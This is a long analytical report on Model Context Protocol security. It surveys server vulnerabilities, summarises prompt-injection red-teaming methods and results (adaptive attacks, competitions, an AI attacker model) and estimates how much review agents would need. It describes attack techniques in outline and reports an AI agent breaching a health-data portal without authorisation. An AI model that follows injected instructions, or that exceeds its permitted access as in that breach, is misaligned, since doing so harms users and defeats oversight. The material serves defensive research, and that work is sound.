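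Zha and colleagues built a scanner for such chains and ran it on 10,121 servers. It reported 27,123 suspected flaws, of which 8,422 involved more than one tool. The researchers checked 150 of the reports by hand, all from a sample of 100 servers, and reproduced 124 of them, including 19 of the 20 chains. That is a good result for a scanner, but they did not check the other 26,973 reports by hand, so 27,123 is a count of suspected flaws rather than confirmed vulnerabilities.

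*Model Context Protocol (MCP) at First Glance* (Hasan, Li and colleagues, 2025) collected 1,899 repositories in March 2025 but analysed only the 583 with at least ten stars. A general-purpose code scanner found vulnerabilities in 42 of the 583, or 7.2%, though this result is often quoted with the wrong denominator. Half of the 42 had exposed credentials, such as OpenAI keys written directly into the code. The scanner found no vulnerabilities in the servers that companies maintain officially for their own products.

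Li and Gao (2025), in *A First Look at the Security Issues in the Model Context Protocol*, collected 67,057 entries from six registries in mid-2025 and found 833 vulnerable servers. All 833 came from four of the registries, and from entries whose code their program could read. The percentages for individual registries imply about 31,000 such entries, with some repositories listed more than once. Li and Gao checked 41 of the 833 by hand and judged 4 to be false alarms.

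Li and Gao also found a weakness in the registries. There were 212 listings that pointed to deleted GitHub accounts, whose names anyone could register again. Another 304 pointed to the old names of renamed accounts. An attacker who claimed one of these names could put a malicious server where the registry sends its users. They did not find that anyone had done so.

Host applications also have flaws. Li and Gao found that when two servers offered a tool with the same name, Cursor, a popular product, always ran the one listed first, even if the model had selected the other. Anbiaee and colleagues had programmed a client to make the same mistake. Cursor's developers acknowledged the behaviour but classified it as a functional issue.

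### Why the rates differ

| Study | What it counted | Method | Main findings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hasan and colleagues | 583 of 1,899 repositories, March 2025 | General code scanner; a tool-poisoning scanner on 73 servers | Vulnerabilities in 42 of the 583 (7.2%); possible tool poisoning in 5.5% of the 73 |
| Li and Gao | 67,057 registry entries, mid-2025, with duplicates | Code scanner, link checks and a search for suspicious wording | 833 vulnerable servers; 18 with suspicious descriptions |
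| Zhou and colleagues | 7,973 live servers | Handshake with each; OAuth tests on 119 | 3,233 without authentication; 325 OAuth flaws in the 119 |
| Sun and colleagues | 39,884 repositories | Code analysis, then a working exploit through an agent | 106 new flaws of three kinds |
| Padilla | 640 live servers, July 2026 | Attacks on 414 of them | 68 vulnerabilities confirmed by hand |
| Kraishan | 21,643 registry servers, August 2026 | Comparison of versions for 8,900; pattern search in the code of 14,353 | 51.1% of the 8,900 changed; about 7.6% of the 14,353 with a serious weakness |
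| Zha and colleagues | 10,121 servers | Code analysis with a language model; 150 reports checked by hand | 27,123 reports; 124 of the 150 confirmed |

Comparing the percentages in this table can't show whether MCP servers are getting safer. For example, four of the studies looked for tool poisoning and got very different results. Hasan and colleagues found possible cases in four of 73 servers (5.5%). Padilla's program flagged 47 of 414 (11%). Li and Gao found 18 servers with suspicious descriptions, most of them built to demonstrate the attack. Kraishan found none in 14,353.

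These studies looked for slightly different things. Padilla's category includes tools whose definitions change between requests without notice, which can happen for innocent reasons. Kraishan searched for four patterns of overt instruction and would have missed disguised instructions. None of the four studies describes a poisoned server that had attacked a user.

Researchers also disagree about what counts as a flaw. If a server offers a tool for running commands, Sun and colleagues do not count that as a vulnerability, because the tool is working as intended. Padilla counts it as an exposure if the tool requires no credential. Zha and colleagues count it if an attacker can get around the tool's list of forbidden commands. Developers can disagree with researchers too. When Zha and colleagues reported a flaw in a widely used browser-automation server, its maintainers first called it out of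 scope, but the unsafe behaviour was later fixed.

The vulnerability rate a survey reports can depend as much on the scanner as on the servers. Sun and colleagues ran two existing MCP scanners on 130 servers that two experts had cleared of the three kinds of flaw the study covered. One scanner flagged 56 of them and the other flagged 32. Some of these flags may have correctly identified other kinds of flaw, but a survey using either scanner could report that about a quarter or more of a fairly clean group was vulnerable.

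Kraishan dealt with this problem better than most. A first pass found serious weaknesses in 11.1% of servers. Kraishan then examined 294 of the scanner's findings by hand and judged only 165 to be real. Accuracy varied by type of weakness. Of the 42 findings about unpinned dependencies, where a server accepts whatever version of another package is available, 39 were real, compared with only 7 of 42 about command injection. Correcting for false findings lowered the estimate for serious weaknesses to about 7.6%, and the estimate for command injection from 1.06% to 0.18%. The corrected figure for serious weaknesses is close to Hasan and colleagues' 7.2%, but the agreement means little because the two studies used different scanners and definitions.

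Finally, a repository, a registry entry and a running server are different units. One repository may appear in four registries and run at a hundred companies, or it may have no users. *A Measurement Study of Model Context Protocol Ecosystem* (2025) examined six MCP marketplaces and classified more than half of the projects as low-value or abandoned. In Kraishan's census, the median server had one star. A rate that weights these servers the same as one with thousands of users is a poor measure of the risk to a typical user.

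Users cannot rely on popularity alone to judge a server's security. Kraishan found no correlation between a server's stars and its number of findings. Popular servers had fewer serious weaknesses than other servers of the same size and age, but they also tend to contain more code, which brings more findings.

Comparisons within a single study are safer, and in most of them the most common flaws are familiar ones from web security. Kraishan found missing authentication to be by far the most common serious weakness, and Li and Gao found 833 servers with vulnerable code against 18 with suspicious descriptions. Hasan and colleagues are the exception. They found tool poisoning to be more common than exposed credentials, but their rate for tool poisoning is based on four servers.

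The public record of known flaws is small by comparison. *Tracing MCP Security Vulnerabilities* (2026) started with 119 CVE records that seemed to concern MCP, but only 24 in its February 2026 snapshot actually did, partly because the abbreviation has other meanings. Most of the 24 were of high or critical severity. *Mitigating Taint-Style Vulnerabilities in MCP Servers via Security-Aware Tool Descriptions* (2026) collected 53 vulnerabilities in 45 servers. A single project by Sun and colleagues then added 67 CVE identifiers, so the size of the record depends heavily on who has searched for flaws.

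### Attacks and accidents

News reports often use the word "attack" for a researcher's demonstration, a crime and an agent's own misbehaviour. These call for different responses and differ greatly as evidence of harm. The five cases below, from 2025 and 2026, include all three, along with two exposures in which researchers found unprotected access but no sign that anyone had used it.

**Malicious packages for Cursor users (2025, criminal attack).** Attackers published three packages on npm, the main catalogue of JavaScript software, that stole credentials from people who used Cursor. Hasan and colleagues report over 4,200 victims, although the address of the news article they cite contains the figure 3,200. How the attackers used the stolen credentials has not been established. Nothing in this account suggests that they had to deceive a language model. Criminals have long used this method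 against programmers, and here they used it against users of an AI product.

**Access tokens on a registry (2025, exposure).** The registry mcp.so lets developers post sample settings for their servers. Among 5,659 of these, Li and Gao found nine GitHub tokens that developers had apparently pasted in by mistake, and five still worked in July 2025. Anyone who copied a working token could have rewritten the developer's server and reached its users. The researchers told mcp.so and received no reply, but they later found only one token, which had expired. They report no sign that anyone misused the tokens.

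**Customer database without authentication (exposure).** While sampling open servers, Zhou and colleagues found one connected to a company's customer records. The company had intended the server for internal use but had not set up authentication, so anyone who could connect to it could look up more than 5,000 records containing names, email addresses, phone numbers and home or business addresses. The flaw is now listed as CVE-2025-61510. The researchers showed that outsiders could read the data, but did not establish whether anyone besides themselves had done so.

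**Claude for Chrome (July 2026, laboratory demonstration).** Claude for Chrome is an Anthropic agent that works inside the user's web browser. The company Manifold Security showed that another browser extension could make it read the user's Gmail, Google Docs and calendar. The agent starts one of nine built-in tasks when the user clicks, but it did not check whether the click came from a person, and six lines of code could fake one. According to Constantin (2026), in *AI agent security*, the agent reads the data silently if the user has switched on a mode called "Act without asking". The victim first has to install the malicious extension. This was one of four demonstrations by different research teams in about ten days. Like the WhatsApp demonstration, it showed that an attack was possible but involved no real victim.

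In June 2026, an OpenAI agent breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, with no attacker involved. *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age, November 2026) reports that the government did not learn of the breach until September. The prime minister called the direct effects minor and the incident "completely unacceptable". The established harm is the unauthorised access and the delay of about three months. Scanning for malicious tool descriptions would not help in a case like this, because there was no attacker to write one.

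The only criminal attack among the five exploited a package catalogue. The weak points in three of the others were a misplaced password, a missing login and an unchecked click, respectively. These cases do not show that prompt injection is rare in practice. Investigators know how to look for evidence of a stolen password, but an agent that has followed a hidden instruction may leave only an ordinary-looking tool call, if the server logs its calls at all.

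### What nobody has counted

Measuring how dangerous agents are in use requires the number of incidents and the number of occasions on which one could have happened, and neither is available. OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving by 16 October 2026, according to *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Fortune, October 2026). Whether 19 is a high number depends on how many tasks the agents performed. A rise in reported cases could mean that agents had become less safe, that people were using them more, or that companies had become more honest.

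The studies of servers have the same gap. Zhou and colleagues found the customer database they report in a random sample of open servers, but they do not give the sample's size, so nobody can estimate how many more there are among the 3,233. Download figures do not help much either, since an automated build may download the same software kit hundreds of times without a person using it.

Private deployments are the other large gap. Many MCP servers run on the user's own computer, where internet scans cannot reach them, and Padilla thinks these may be the majority. Kraishan could not obtain code for 7,290 of the 21,643 servers in the official registry. Servers inside company networks are often in no public registry, and they are the most likely to be connected to payroll, medical records and customer accounts. They may be better protected than public servers because companies employ security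 staff, or less protected because their developers assume that no outsider will ever connect. Researchers could examine the customer database, one of these internal servers, only because somebody had put it on the internet by mistake.

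## How are agents tested, and what can a result show?

Someone with permission to test a private deployment can learn much more about it than an internet scan would show. How much depends on the method, and most assessments combine several of these:

| Method | What goes in | What comes out | Main cost | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threat modelling | A description of the system and its likely attackers | A ranked list of threats | Time of people who know the system | Whether any listed flaw exists |
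| Static analysis | Code, settings, tool descriptions | Suspicious lines | Checking the reports by hand | Code on other people's machines; what the model will do |
| Dynamic testing | A running copy and chosen inputs | Observed behaviour | Building a safe test copy | Inputs nobody tried |
| Fixed benchmark | An agent and a set list of attacks | An attack success rate | Running the model; updating the list | Attacks invented since |
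| Adaptive red teaming | An agent and attackers who learn from its responses | Working attacks | Skilled people or many model queries | Attacks these attackers did not think of |
| Formal analysis | A mathematical model of the protocol's rules | A sequence of steps that breaks a requirement, or none within set limits | Building the model | Anything the model leaves out |
| Testing by AI systems | A target, a goal and an AI attacker | Working attacks, in large numbers | Computing power | Attacks unlike those the AI has learned |

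### Choosing what to test

Researchers can build a threat model without running any software. Huang and colleagues built one for MCP before they tested the seven applications described earlier. They listed 57 threats across the host and client, the model, the server, its data stores and the authorisation server. They scored each threat with the DREAD scheme, which adds five ratings from 0 to 10 for damage, ease of reproduction, ease of exploitation, number of users affected and ease of discovery. Prompt injection scored the full 50 points. Tool poisoning, which they chose for their experiments, scored 46.5.

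The DREAD scores are the researchers' judgments and are less precise than they look. Missing audit records got only 15 points, partly because the researchers rated this weakness hard for an attacker to discover. But missing records also stop investigators from finding the cause of an attack, and DREAD has no rating for that. Another team could reasonably have ranked the weakness much higher. A threat model is still a good way to decide where to test.

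### False alarms and missed flaws

Running static analysis on thousands of servers takes little effort. Most of the work comes afterwards, when people check the reports. Zha and colleagues failed to confirm 26 of the 150 reports they checked, a false discovery rate of 17%. The false positive rate is a different measure, the share of clean servers that a scanner flags, and confusing the two can make a scanner look much better than it is. Suppose 50 of 1,000 servers have a flaw, and a scanner catches 45 of them but also flags 95 of the 950 clean ones. Its false positive rate is 10%, but its false discovery rate is 68%, because 95 of its 140 reports are wrong.

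Missed flaws are harder to count because nobody knows the true total. Kraishan read 120 files in which the scanner had found nothing and judged that two contained a real issue. That is 1.7%, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.5% to 5.9%. At that rate, 10,000 unflagged files would include about 170 with a real issue. One person did all the labelling, so a second reviewer might have reached a different figure.

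*When MCP Servers Attack* (2025) tested two open-source scanners on 120 malicious servers, ten for each of twelve kinds of attack, and both had limited success. One scanner has to launch a server to inspect it, so any malicious start-up code runs before the scan finishes. Anyone using it on unknown servers should do so on an isolated machine.

Confirming static analysis findings with a working attack removes most false alarms. Sun and colleagues' program does this, and it raised no false alarms on the 130 servers that experts had cleared. But it misses some vulnerable servers because it does not yet look for SQL injection and certain other flaws.

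### Running the attack

For each application and each attack, Huang and colleagues connected the application to a malicious server on their own machine and made an innocent request, such as adding 12 and 12. They looked for warnings, requests for approval, log entries and signs that the attack had worked. Of the 28 combinations, they classed 16 as safe, 7 as partly safe and 5 as unsafe. Cursor failed all four tests. The fifth unsafe result came from Cline, another coding assistant, which downloaded a script from the internet and ran it.

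Small choices in the test affected these results. Cursor and Cline rejected script addresses containing "attacker.com" but accepted ones that looked ordinary, so a tester who tried only the obvious address would have recorded a pass. Both also ran the script only "when explicitly instructed", which makes this weaker evidence of tool poisoning than an attack that starts when a user asks for a sum. Gemini CLI and Claude Code passed the phishing test because they run in a text terminal, where the researchers could not produce a disguised link. Their passes do not show whether their models would resist the instruction elsewhere.

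Testers can also probe live servers, as Padilla did, but only with inputs harmless enough to send to a stranger's machine.

### Fixed attacks and attackers who adapt

A benchmark is a dynamic test that other people can repeat. AgentDojo, a benchmark from researchers at ETH Zurich, provides simulated tools for office work, travel, messaging and banking. Each test pairs a legitimate request with data that contains a malicious instruction, and the attack succeeds if the agent carries it out. The benchmark has 97 user tasks and 629 security cases, according to *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026).

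In January 2025, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the part of NIST that evaluates AI models, used the AgentDojo benchmark to test an agent built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* describes how staff first spent several days fixing bugs in the benchmark and adding tasks. The strongest existing attack then succeeded 11% of the time. The staff next worked with red teamers from the UK AI Security Institute to write attacks for this model, developing them on a random subset of the office tasks and trying them on tasks they had held back. The best new attack succeeded 81% of the time, and the new attacks also worked in the travel, messaging and banking environments.

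The model is now old, and the 81% figure is weak evidence about its successors. But both numbers came from tests of the same model, so the whole difference was due to the attackers' effort.

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) makes the same comparison for 12 published defences. Some protect against prompt injection and others against jailbreaks, in which the user tries to get forbidden output from the model. One of the paper's automated attacks tries a set of texts, scores them by the target's responses, keeps the best and has a language model rewrite them. Attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12 defences, although the original papers had reported success rates near zero for the majority.

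One of the 12 defences, prompt sandwiching, repeats the user's request after the untrusted text to keep the model on the user's task. AgentDojo's fixed attacks succeeded as little as 1% of the time against this defence and a similar one, while the automated search succeeded more than 95% of the time. One successful attack presented the malicious task as a necessary first step in the user's own task, which repeating the request does nothing to counter.

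*Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026), a later study, found a smaller difference between fixed and adaptive attacks. In its tests with a small Qwen model, the strongest fixed attack on each defence succeeded 21.7% of the time on average, and the strongest adaptive attack 41.8%. Adaptive attacks succeeded at most 50% of the time against a group of defences that includes PIGuard, MELON and MetaSecAlign, while Nasr and colleagues had reached 71%, 95% and 96% against those three. The two teams used different models as well as different attack programs, so the attacks may not explain the whole difference. Still, an attack success rate depends on the attack as well as the defence, so a low rate may just mean the attack was weak.

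*RAISED* (2026) tested its own defence and several others with an automated attack program. In most cases, the program never got even a partial success to learn from. Unusually, the paper states that a failed search is not evidence of robustness, and it limits its claims to fixed attacks.

### Public competitions

Human attackers still outperformed automated search in 2025. Nasr and colleagues held a contest with more than 500 participants, who collectively broke every scenario in a subset, while the search program broke 69% of them.

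The most detailed results on agents come from a three-week competition that offered $40,000 in prizes. In *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) report that 464 people attacked 13 models in 41 scenarios. To succeed, an attack had to make the agent do something harmful and hide it from the user. In one scenario, a marketing email had to get the agent to mark a message about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of its summary. Participants made 271,588 attempts, of which 8,648 succeeded (3.2%). The prize money came to less than $5 per successful attack, though the organisers also paid for staff and computing.

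Attack success rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. These rates count every attempt, including those by beginners. Participants broke Opus 4.5 in 13 of the 37 scenarios in the final results (35%), which is a better indication of whether a determined attacker can get through.

But participants had advantages that most criminals lack. They saw the conversation so far and knew which action they had to trigger. The researchers therefore call their rates an upper bound for attacks within a single turn. They also switched off step-by-step reasoning in most of the models, which may have made those models easier to fool. Several co-authors work for companies whose models were in the contest.

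Dziemian and colleagues then reran 2,679 successful attacks on all the models. Attacks that had worked on Opus 4.5 succeeded 44% to 81% of the time on each of the other models. None of the attacks that had worked on Qwen3 VL, one of the weaker models, succeeded on Opus 4.5. A benchmark built from attacks on weak models will therefore make a strong model look more secure than it is. CAISI, which helped with the analysis, argues in *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* that contests are particularly useful for models that already resist known attacks.

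### Checking a protocol's rules

Formal analysis can examine every possible sequence of steps, but only within a simplified mathematical model. In *Formal Security Analysis of Agent Protocol Composition*, Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) applied it to MCP, A2A and three other agent protocols. They collected the specifications by hand and used software to help turn the text into precise rules about who may do what and when. They then stated security requirements, such as that access should end with the session that created it. A program called a model checker searched sequences of up to 12 operations for any that broke a requirement.

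In one such sequence for MCP, which does not require an attacker, a session opens and then closes, but its credential is never revoked.

The researchers applied 11 requirements to each of the five protocols, for a total of 55 cases. Ten passed, ten did not apply and 35 failed. Tests on real software confirmed 12 of the failures, and the other 23 are findings about the specifications only. The researchers also modelled eight combinations, such as MCP with A2A or two MCP servers together, and 30 of 43 requirements failed. A failing check took less than five minutes of computing. The slow part is the human work of collecting the documents and writing code to connect the checker to each protocol's software.

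A protocol can fail a requirement that is not in its own specification. For example, A2A does not limit how far an agent can pass on authority that another agent gave it. Zheng and colleagues think it should, so they count this as a design gap. In another case, MCP's own specification says that servers must sanitise tool outputs, but the official software kit did no sanitising, and all five test injections passed through unchanged.

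The method cannot estimate how often a language model will obey a hidden instruction, so it can show that a harmful sequence is possible but not that it is likely. Zheng and colleagues also checked only pairs of protocols or servers, because larger combinations have too many states to search. Their results apply to particular versions. MCP no longer has sessions, for instance, so applying the session finding to the current protocol would require rebuilding the protocol model.

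Formal analysis may become easier. *MASTA* (2026) describes a team of AI agents that turns a plain-language protocol description into a model for Tamarin, a widely used verification program that few people outside a small community of specialists can operate. If the agents misread the description, Tamarin's results will apply to a different protocol, so a person still needs to check the model against the description.

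### AI systems as testers

*Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) used a language model as an attacker that revised its strategy over hundreds of rounds. The attacker made more than 20,000 attempts to extract secrets from the target model's context, across nine defensive set-ups. Every defence that relied on the target model to protect itself eventually failed. In separate tests with default safety settings, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.4 leaked all their secrets within ten rounds. Claude Sonnet 4.6 took longer but also leaked all three of its secrets.

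Only an output filter, ordinary code that checks each reply before the user sees it, prevented every leak in 15,000 attacks. For an agent, the developer would have to apply the same check to tool calls, since an agent can also leak a secret by emailing it.

OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026) describes a model trained specifically to attack other models. The attacker earned a reward for each successful attack, while the defending models earned rewards for resisting and finishing their original tasks. On a replica of the arena from Dziemian and colleagues' competition, GPT-Red broke GPT-5.1 in 84% of scenarios, compared with 13% for human red teamers. Nine months earlier, Nasr and colleagues had found humans ahead of AI attackers. The two studies involved different targets and people, and OpenAI did not state in its announcement how many attempts each side had, but AI attackers have clearly improved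 a great deal.

GPT-Red also attacked a real system, an AI agent that runs a vending machine in OpenAI's office. It practised on a simulation and then used its attacks on the live agent. It achieved all three of its goals, getting the agent to cut the price of an expensive item to $0.50, order a new item worth over $100 to sell for $0.50, and cancel another customer's order.

OpenAI says training GPT-Red used as much computing as some of its largest post-training runs, which shape a model's behaviour after it has learned from text. The company keeps GPT-Red private to stop criminals from using it, but this also prevents outside assessors from using it.

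OpenAI used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6, and the strongest version, Sol, then failed on only 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct attacks, which arrive in the chat itself. That rate partly reflects training against the same attacker. Indirect attacks, which arrive in content such as web pages and emails, had an average success rate of 3.77% against Sol, about 75 times as high, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026).

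AI systems also do conventional security testing. The security company Gray Swan reports that its December 2025 study with Stanford found specialised agents could outperform most human professionals in real penetration tests, at much lower cost.

Large automated tests need automated judges, which can be wrong. Nasr and colleagues warn that a model judging whether an attack succeeded is vulnerable to the same kinds of manipulation as the model under attack, and they checked their own successful attacks by hand. A simple program is more reliable for simple questions, such as whether the agent called a certain tool. Dziemian and colleagues used a program to check for tool calls and a language model to judge whether the agent had concealed the attack.

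### What repeated attempts show

If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. With a 1% success rate and 100 attempts, that is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%.

A test in which no attack succeeds is weaker evidence of security than it looks. Suppose a tester makes 300 independent attempts and none succeeds. If the true success rate were 1%, there would still be about a 5% chance of this result, since 0.99^300 is 0.049. The 95% upper bound on the rate is therefore about 1%. When no attempt succeeds, this bound is roughly 3 divided by the number of attempts, so lowering it to 0.01% takes about 30,000 attempts. Even at a 0.01% success rate, an attacker who gets 100,000 agents to read a malicious hotel listing can expect ten successes.

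The Decoder reports that no attack succeeded against Anthropic's Opus 5 in 129 browser scenarios. If these were 129 independent trials, the one-sided 95% upper bound on the attack success rate would be 2.3%. On a more general benchmark from Gray Swan, attackers given 15 attempts succeeded 2.0% of the time.

Real attempts are rarely independent, partly because some targets are much easier than others. CAISI repeated five attack tasks 25 times each, and the average success rate rose from 57% to 80%. If every attempt had had an independent 57% chance of success, the average would have been practically 100%, because the probability of 25 failures in a row would have been less than one in a billion. Some tasks must have succeeded almost every time and others hardly ever. VentureBeat reports a similar pattern for Claude Opus 4.6 in a graphical interface without extra safeguards, with a success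 rate of 17.8% for one attempt and 78.6% by the 200th. The formula for independent attempts predicts almost exactly 100% by then, so applying it to an average can exaggerate the danger.

Adaptive attackers cause the opposite error. After 300 refusals, they write attempt 301 differently, so its chance of success may differ from that of earlier attempts. In the competition that Dziemian and colleagues describe, successes against Gemini 2.5 Pro and some other models began to rise faster somewhere between 4,000 and 9,000 attempts, possibly because participants had found an effective approach and were reusing it. A tester who stopped before then would have underestimated the success rate and calculated too narrow a margin of error.

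Once an attacker has a text that works, the relevant success rate is how often it works again. For the Claude and GPT models in the competition, that was at least half the time. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports similar evidence from an earlier contest, in which nearly 2,000 people attacked 22 models about 1.8 million times and succeeded over 62,000 times. When the organisers reran a selection of the attacks, most models failed in nearly every scenario within ten tries.

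So 300 clean trials put an upper bound only on the success rate of the attacks tried, not on that of new ones. The same is true of the output filter, where zero leaks in 15,000 attacks would give an upper bound of 0.02% if the attacks had been independent, but they weren't. A better reason to trust the filter is that it is ordinary code, so a reviewer can read it and work out what it will block.

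OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) similarly warns that in tests of the model's alignment, "the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings". It advises reading the test results alongside findings about the model's awareness of being evaluated, because a model that recognises a test may behave differently in ordinary use.

### What a useful report states

A result such as "the travel planner resisted 98% of attacks" is almost meaningless without the test conditions, including the exact versions of the model, the host, each server and the protocol. For example, Huang and colleagues recorded that they tested Cursor 1.6.45, but Cursor selected among several models by default, so nobody can tell which model failed.

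The report should also list the connected tools and what each may do, including which actions need the user's approval. These details can matter a lot. Opus 4.6 failed often in a graphical interface but resisted all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment. For the travel planner, the report might record that the calendar token could add events but not delete them, and that the host asked for approval before payments but not before emails.

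A test report should describe the attacker's effort in as much detail as the system tested. *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (2026) does this well. Its attacker can change a pop-up and the pages it controls, but not the user's task, the agent's instructions or the defence. The adaptive version gets feedback from the defended agent for up to ten rounds. Stating this limit lets readers see that the study does not cover an attacker with a thousand rounds. For human testers, a report should give their number, skill, hours and knowledge of the defence.

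Results should be broken down by task and include the number of attempts. CAISI's 57% average combined sending a harmless email with running a malicious script, a highly consequential task that often succeeded. Results should also show how well the agent still did its job, since an agent that refuses every request will resist every attack. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses* recommends comparing the agent's usefulness with that of an undefended agent and counting how often the defence asks the user for approval. Constant requests annoy users and train them to click "yes".

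Finally, the report should say which changes would void its findings and which tests to repeat after each one. For the travel planner, these would include:

- a different model, or a major update to the host
- a new server or tool, or any edit to an existing tool description
- wider permissions, or switching off the approval step for payments
- a new version of MCP

A server on someone else's machine can change without any of these signs, so findings about it should have an expiry date. Bad results can also become outdated when the model changes. According to OpenAI, a type of direct attack that imitates the model's own reasoning had success rates as high as 95% or more against GPT-5.1 and below 10% against GPT-5.6 Sol.

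## How much review is needed, and how much can be done?

If a new model or an edited tool description can void an assessment, somebody has to keep repeating the work. A simple formula gives the number of people this takes:

reviewers needed = (systems × reviews per system per year × hours per review) ÷ hours one reviewer can give per year

The search engine Censys returned about 21,000 results for MCP servers in May 2026, according to Padilla. As an illustration, suppose each server gets two 20-hour reviews a year, and each reviewer has 1,500 hours a year for reviewing after holidays, training and meetings. That would take 840,000 hours a year, the work of 560 full-time reviewers. Weekly reviews would take 14,560 reviewers.

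Doubling the number of reviews per server adds as much work as doubling the number of servers. In practice, review frequency may matter more because it can vary so widely. Moving from two reviews a year to one a week would add as much work as increasing the number of servers to 546,000.

### Fewer reviews or shorter ones

Risk tiers save work by giving most systems fewer or shorter reviews. Suppose 5% of the 21,000 servers can move money or run commands, and each gets a 20-hour review every month. Another 15% get two such reviews a year, and the remaining 80% get one hour of a person's time a year. This takes about 263 reviewers, less than half of the original 560, although the riskiest servers get six times as many reviews as before. But somebody has to sort the servers correctly, and a server that looks harmless alone may be dangerous when used with another.

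Automated checks mainly reduce the hours per review. If a scanner cuts the human work from 20 hours to five, two reviews a year would take 140 people, and weekly reviews would take 3,640.

A program that compares each server with its last approved version reduces the frequency of reviews instead, because people review a server only after it changes. Kraishan's census of MCP's official registry gives a rough idea of how often that happens. It covers 21,643 servers (a different list from the Censys results, despite the similar number) and 37,160 updates over about a year. Reviewing each server at first publication and after each update would take 58,803 reviews, or 784 reviewers at 20 hours per review. This is far closer to the twice-yearly figure than to the weekly one. It could be too high, since many updates are trivial, or too low, because many servers had been listed for only part of the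 year and the registry does not record changes to tool definitions.

### Hours and prices

Companies that sell MCP audits advertise very different amounts of work. Digital Applied estimates that a typical audit of one server takes about four hours, using a checklist of 75 yes-or-no questions that an engineer can answer from the code and settings. Zealynx's *MCP Security Audit* offers three days of a senior auditor's time for $1,500. Zealynx deducts this from the price of a full audit, so the offer is partly an advertisement and may not cover the cost of the work.

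Audits of important open-source software cost far more. The Open Source Technology Improvement Fund (OSTIF) arranges them for the Cloud Native Computing Foundation (CNCF), which looks after Kubernetes and other software that runs large online services. OSTIF's *CNCF Managed Audit Program Report 2025* (2026) gives a total of more than $500,000 for 13 audits, some unfinished, or at least $38,000 each on average. It doesn't give hours, but at an assumed rate of $250 an hour, $38,000 would pay for about 150 hours.

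| Type of review | Hours | Reviewers for two a year | Reviewers for one a week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checklist (Digital Applied) | 4 | 112 | 2,912 |
| Illustrative example | 20 | 560 | 14,560 |
| Three eight-hour days (Zealynx) | 24 | 672 | 17,472 |
| Full open-source audit (OSTIF's price, assumed hourly rate) | 150 | 4,200 | 109,200 |

All four rows assume 21,000 servers and 1,500 hours per reviewer. The length of the review alone changes the answer by a factor of almost 40. Most MCP servers are much smaller than Kubernetes, so few would need 150 hours. Four hours is enough to notice a missing login or a token with too many permissions, but it leaves little time to find out how often a model follows an instruction planted in the server's data.

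At OSTIF's average price, 42,000 reviews a year would cost about $1.6 billion. OSTIF's *2025 Annual Report* (2026) lists $2.8 million in spending on open-source security for 2025, up from $1.85 million in 2024 (OSTIF, 2025). The $2.8 million paid for eight audit firms to review 49 projects, and OSTIF published 24 audits.

### How many agents get a review?

The 21,000 servers are only those a search engine can find. Gravitee, which sells software for managing agents, says in a press release carried by CIO Dive (2026) that corporations run more than 3 million agents. Reviewing each one twice a year, at 20 hours per review, would take 80,000 people. Many of these agents are presumably copies of the same products and could share most of a review, though each company would still have to check its own permissions and connections.

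Many companies do not know how many agents they have. In Okta's *Global CISO Insights 2026*, a vendor survey of more than 300 security chiefs, only 47% were confident they could identify every agent in their organisation. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group, found in a survey that 82% of enterprises had agents they had not known about.

The World Economic Forum's *Global Cybersecurity Outlook 2026* (2026) has the best available figures on how often companies review AI tools. It surveyed 804 respondents in 92 countries, according to AB magazine. The share of organisations that assess the security of AI tools before deploying them rose from 37% in 2025 to 64% in 2026. Of all the organisations, 40% review tools periodically and 24% assess them once. About 60% therefore review a tool once or never, and would miss a later change. The question covered every kind of AI tool, and "periodic"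 could mean monthly or every three years.

Gravitee's vendor survey is much bleaker. According to Shadow AI Watch, it found that only 14.4% of agents went live with full security approval. The survey's two samples, of 750 and 919 people, came from companies already aware of AI. Second-hand accounts also conflict. Shadow AI Watch says that 47% of agents are not actively monitored or secured, while Infonaligy says that 47% are actively secured. The survey is therefore a poor basis for a precise estimate of how many agents go unreviewed.

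Surveys that ask managers how secure their own systems are may also be unreliable. SecureWorld's *Enterprises Say Their AI Agents Are Secure; the Data Say Otherwise* (2026) describes a survey of 202 IT and security leaders for Cequence, a security vendor. Of them, 94% were confident that their agents had no more access than they needed, but only 33% had done the work to ensure it.

### Waiting for approval

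Companies that do review agents report delays. NetFoundry's *The Real Reason for AI Deployment Delays* describes a survey of 200 leaders at companies with at least 1,000 employees. Network and firewall changes for AI projects took eight days on average, and 54% of the companies reported delays of a week or more. In an article republished as HKU SPACE's *Securing AI agents*, Amazon Web Services (AWS) and Cisco say manual security review can delay an application by up to several weeks, but they give no data. NetFoundry, AWS and Cisco all sell products meant to shorten these delays.

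SecurityBrief US reports that in another vendor survey, of 250 security professionals, 98% said security and data concerns had affected their agent projects. That figure includes projects that went ahead with an extra review step or a narrower scope, so some respondents may have had a review that worked.

These figures cannot be used in the formula as hours per review because they include waiting time as well as work. A review that takes four hours of work can wait three weeks in a queue. NetFoundry's respondents blamed compliance approvals and dependence on other teams equally, and hiring more security reviewers would do little to shorten the wait for another team.

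### The people available

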